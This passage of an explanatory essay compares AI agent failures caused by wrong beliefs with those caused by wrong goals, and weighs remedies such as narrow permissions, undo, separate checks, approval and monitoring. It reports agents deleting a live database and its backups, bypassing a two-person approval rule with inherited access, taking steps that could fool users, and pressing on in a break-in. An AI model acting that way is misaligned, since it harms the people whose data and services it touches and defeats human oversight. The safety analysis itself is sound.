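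The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents built on the same model may fail together, but that evidence from deployed systems is limited. In one case recorded by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a security check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault appeared in more than 170 applications. Incident statistics can hide the scale of such a fault because registries may count it as one incident, however many people it affects.

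Copies of an agent share wrong goals as well as wrong beliefs, so sharing doesn't by itself make wrong beliefs the greater danger. Copies with the same wrong goal might also help one another, while copies with the same false belief just repeat the same mistake. But because copies share beliefs, accidents aren't necessarily small or scattered.

### Whether anyone notices in time

People often discover a wrong belief as soon as an agent acts on it, because a command fails or a user finds that a folder is missing, whereas a wrong goal may produce only good results until circumstances change. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated such a goal in a maze where an agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers put twice as many keys as chests in the maze,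 the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Even a long series of tests with more chests than keys might not have revealed the problem.

Wrong beliefs can stay hidden too. Nobody noticed Lovable's faulty security check before the applications went into use, and a false belief about a rare state may cause no trouble for years. Some errors are obvious immediately, but too late to prevent the damage. In another case in the study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

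An agent with a wrong goal may also have a reason to hide what it does. In five of METR's 44 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that had erased the evidence might never have appeared on the list.

### What reduces the harm

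Some remedies correct an agent's beliefs, and others limit what it can do, regardless of what it believes or wants. Better information helps an agent that is trying to avoid damage, but it can make a misaligned agent more dangerous, as in the earlier example of the cleaning agent.

**Varied training** can correct both kinds of fault. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that training data seem to matter most for how well the taxi networks represent the city. They suggest training more on long rides when the destination is still far away, where many of the illegal turns occurred. Raising the share of such situations from 0.1% to 5% would give errors in them 50 times as much weight. Beckmann and colleagues have not tested this, and the chess and Go results described earlier suggest that some faults would remain.

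Moving the coin in a few levels was enough to improve the CoinRun agent's goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed may therefore differ greatly between settings. Developers also have to guess which situations to vary, and an agent that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

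**Checking before an irreversible act** can prevent different failures depending on who does the checking. An agent with the right goal can look inside a folder before deleting it, but an agent with a wrong goal may skip the check or ignore the result. A separate program or a person can stop either agent. For example, a program could compare the folder with a list of live data and block the deletion if it finds a match. The check still depends on accurate information, as the Austin school-bus case showed.

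The evidence that human approval prevents accidents is weaker than it looks. Among the registry's records of generative agents that acted themselves, 8% of those for agents needing approval involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most of the records for agents needing approval came from researchers who had reported a weakness before it caused harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full collection for how each event became public, the figures were 41% and 45%. The registry has too few actual failures of agents needing approval to show whether approval helps.

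Reviewers can also become careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so required extra effort. A person with an hour to review 500 requests has about seven seconds for each. If only five involve irreversible acts and the rest go ahead without review, the same person has 12 minutes for each of the five. Approval is therefore more likely to work if companies reserve it for irreversible acts.

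**Abstaining when unsure** means that an agent stops or asks for help when the chance of a mistake is too high. Given the gains and losses in the earlier folder example, the agent should delete only if the chance that the folder is live is below 1 in 1,001, so it should stop even when it is 99.8% sure that the folder is a spare copy. Its probability estimates therefore have to be very accurate. The misinformed agent in the example would not stop, because it put the chance at 1 in 10,000, so abstaining does not prevent errors that an agent is confident about.

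The evidence for this remedy in agents is indirect. As described earlier, recent agents are better calibrated but not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Abstaining does little about wrong goals. The indifferent agent in the folder example counts the loss of a live folder as only 1, so it would delete the folder unless it thought it was more likely live than not.

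Narrow permissions limit the damage from either cause. An agent that can open only the folders its task requires can't delete another team's archive, whether it mistakes the archive for a spare copy or doesn't care. The limits have to apply to the agent itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon that inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

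Such cases show what can happen without effective limits, but not how many accidents such limits prevent. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed, and prevented accidents seldom become public. The logical case for narrow permissions is still strong, because an agent can't misuse access that it doesn't have and can't obtain. But narrow permissions also limit the useful work an agent can do.

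**Undo** turns a permanent loss into a delay. Instead of deleting a folder, the system can move it to storage that the agent can't change and keep it there for 30 days. Without that protection, the agent could delete the stored copy too, as happened when a database was deleted along with its backups. Another agent, while clearing a project's temporary files, used a command that bypasses the recycle bin and deleted an entire section of a disk. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that attempts to recover the files largely failed.

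Undo helps with either cause as long as someone notices the loss before the stored copy expires. An agent that hides its actions could delay discovery until after that point. Some actions also can't really be undone. A company can delete a message that exposed private data, but recipients who have read it will still know what it said.

**Monitoring internal signals of localization** might warn people before an agent acts in the wrong place. In the taxi network, the signal for the true corner had a median strength of 360 during slips that the network recovered from. The median was 244 when an overlapping wrong corner took over and caused an illegal turn, and 171 when the position was almost completely lost. An alarm that sounds when the signal falls below around 300 might catch many of the serious slips. These medians don't show how often it would give false alarms, and nobody has shown that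 such an alarm prevents accidents. It would also have to measure interference, which can cause an illegal turn even when the right corner has the strongest signal.

Researchers knew every intersection in Manhattan in advance, but they have no comparable list of the situations that a language model represents. A simpler precaution would be to ask an agent which machine and account it is using and have a separate program check the answer. This could reveal some localization errors without access to the agent's internal activity. Neither method would detect an agent that represents its situation correctly but has a wrong goal.

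The table shows which measures help with each cause:

| Measure | Harm from a wrong belief | Harm from a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training | Reduces it, if training covers the relevant situations | Reduces it, unless the agent behaves well only in training |
| The agent checks the facts itself | Reduces it | Little effect, and may make the agent more effective |
| A separate check before an irreversible act | Reduces it | Reduces it |
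| Abstaining when unsure | Reduces it when the agent has doubts | Little effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limits it | Limits it, unless the agent obtains more access |
| Undo | Limits it, if someone notices in time | Limits it, though the agent may hide the loss |
| Monitoring localization | Might reduce it | No direct effect |

### How capability and access change the priority

A company can start by limiting its agents' permissions, providing a way to undo their actions and checking their work separately, without knowing why they fail. This is a considerable advantage because it is hard to tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal, even after an accident. Deciding where to put the remaining effort is harder than choosing these first measures.

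There is a good case for addressing wrong beliefs before bad goals in ordinary business agents. People already lose files and money when agents misread a situation, and the company can often help by supplying a missing fact or a clear label. It can test the fix immediately, without a theory of what the agent wants. If many customers use the same model, correcting one shared false belief could prevent accidents for all of them. Many agents also have too little access to cause a catastrophe, even with a very bad goal.

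The main argument for putting wrong goals first is that they will matter more as agents improve. For the reasons given earlier, ordinary development tends to correct wrong beliefs more than wrong goals that pass every test, and an agent with such a goal becomes more dangerous as its plans get longer. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in suggest that wrong goals are already a problem, since the model often continued even when it said its target might be real.

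A rough calculation shows how an agent's access can change which failure deserves more effort. Suppose wrong beliefs cause 100 accidents a year at a company, each costing $10,000, or $1 million in total. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a wrong goal leads an agent to do as much damage as its access allows. If that limit is $100 million, the expected loss from wrong goals is $100,000 a year, a tenth of the loss from wrong beliefs. If the limit is $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, ten times the loss from wrong beliefs.

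Effort should also go where it achieves the most. Suppose a given budget could either prevent half of the accidents from wrong beliefs or reduce the chance of a disaster from a wrong goal by 5%. In the $10 billion case, each use of the money would save $500,000 a year. Working on beliefs would save more if the possible damage were smaller, and working on goals would save more if it were larger. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a disaster from a wrong goal. A company can still estimate how much damage its agents could do with their present access, and reduce it.

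Companies that use agents also have different options from those that develop them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on the model. A hospital or a bank can restrict an agent's access but usually can't retrain its goals. The developer can change the training, and a wrong goal in its model could affect every customer. So it makes sense for developers to put a larger share of their effort into goals than their customers do.

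An agent that sorts files in one folder with a reliable backup could do little harm even if it were thoroughly misaligned, so most of the remaining effort should go into correcting its wrong beliefs. An agent that can manage cloud accounts, create new credentials and work for days without review needs much more work on its goals. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Since then, according to Eastern Eye, hundreds of agents have worked together in a hacking campaign against a software repository. Whatever its cause, the attack weakens the assumption that agents now in use are too limited for a wrong goal to do serious damage.
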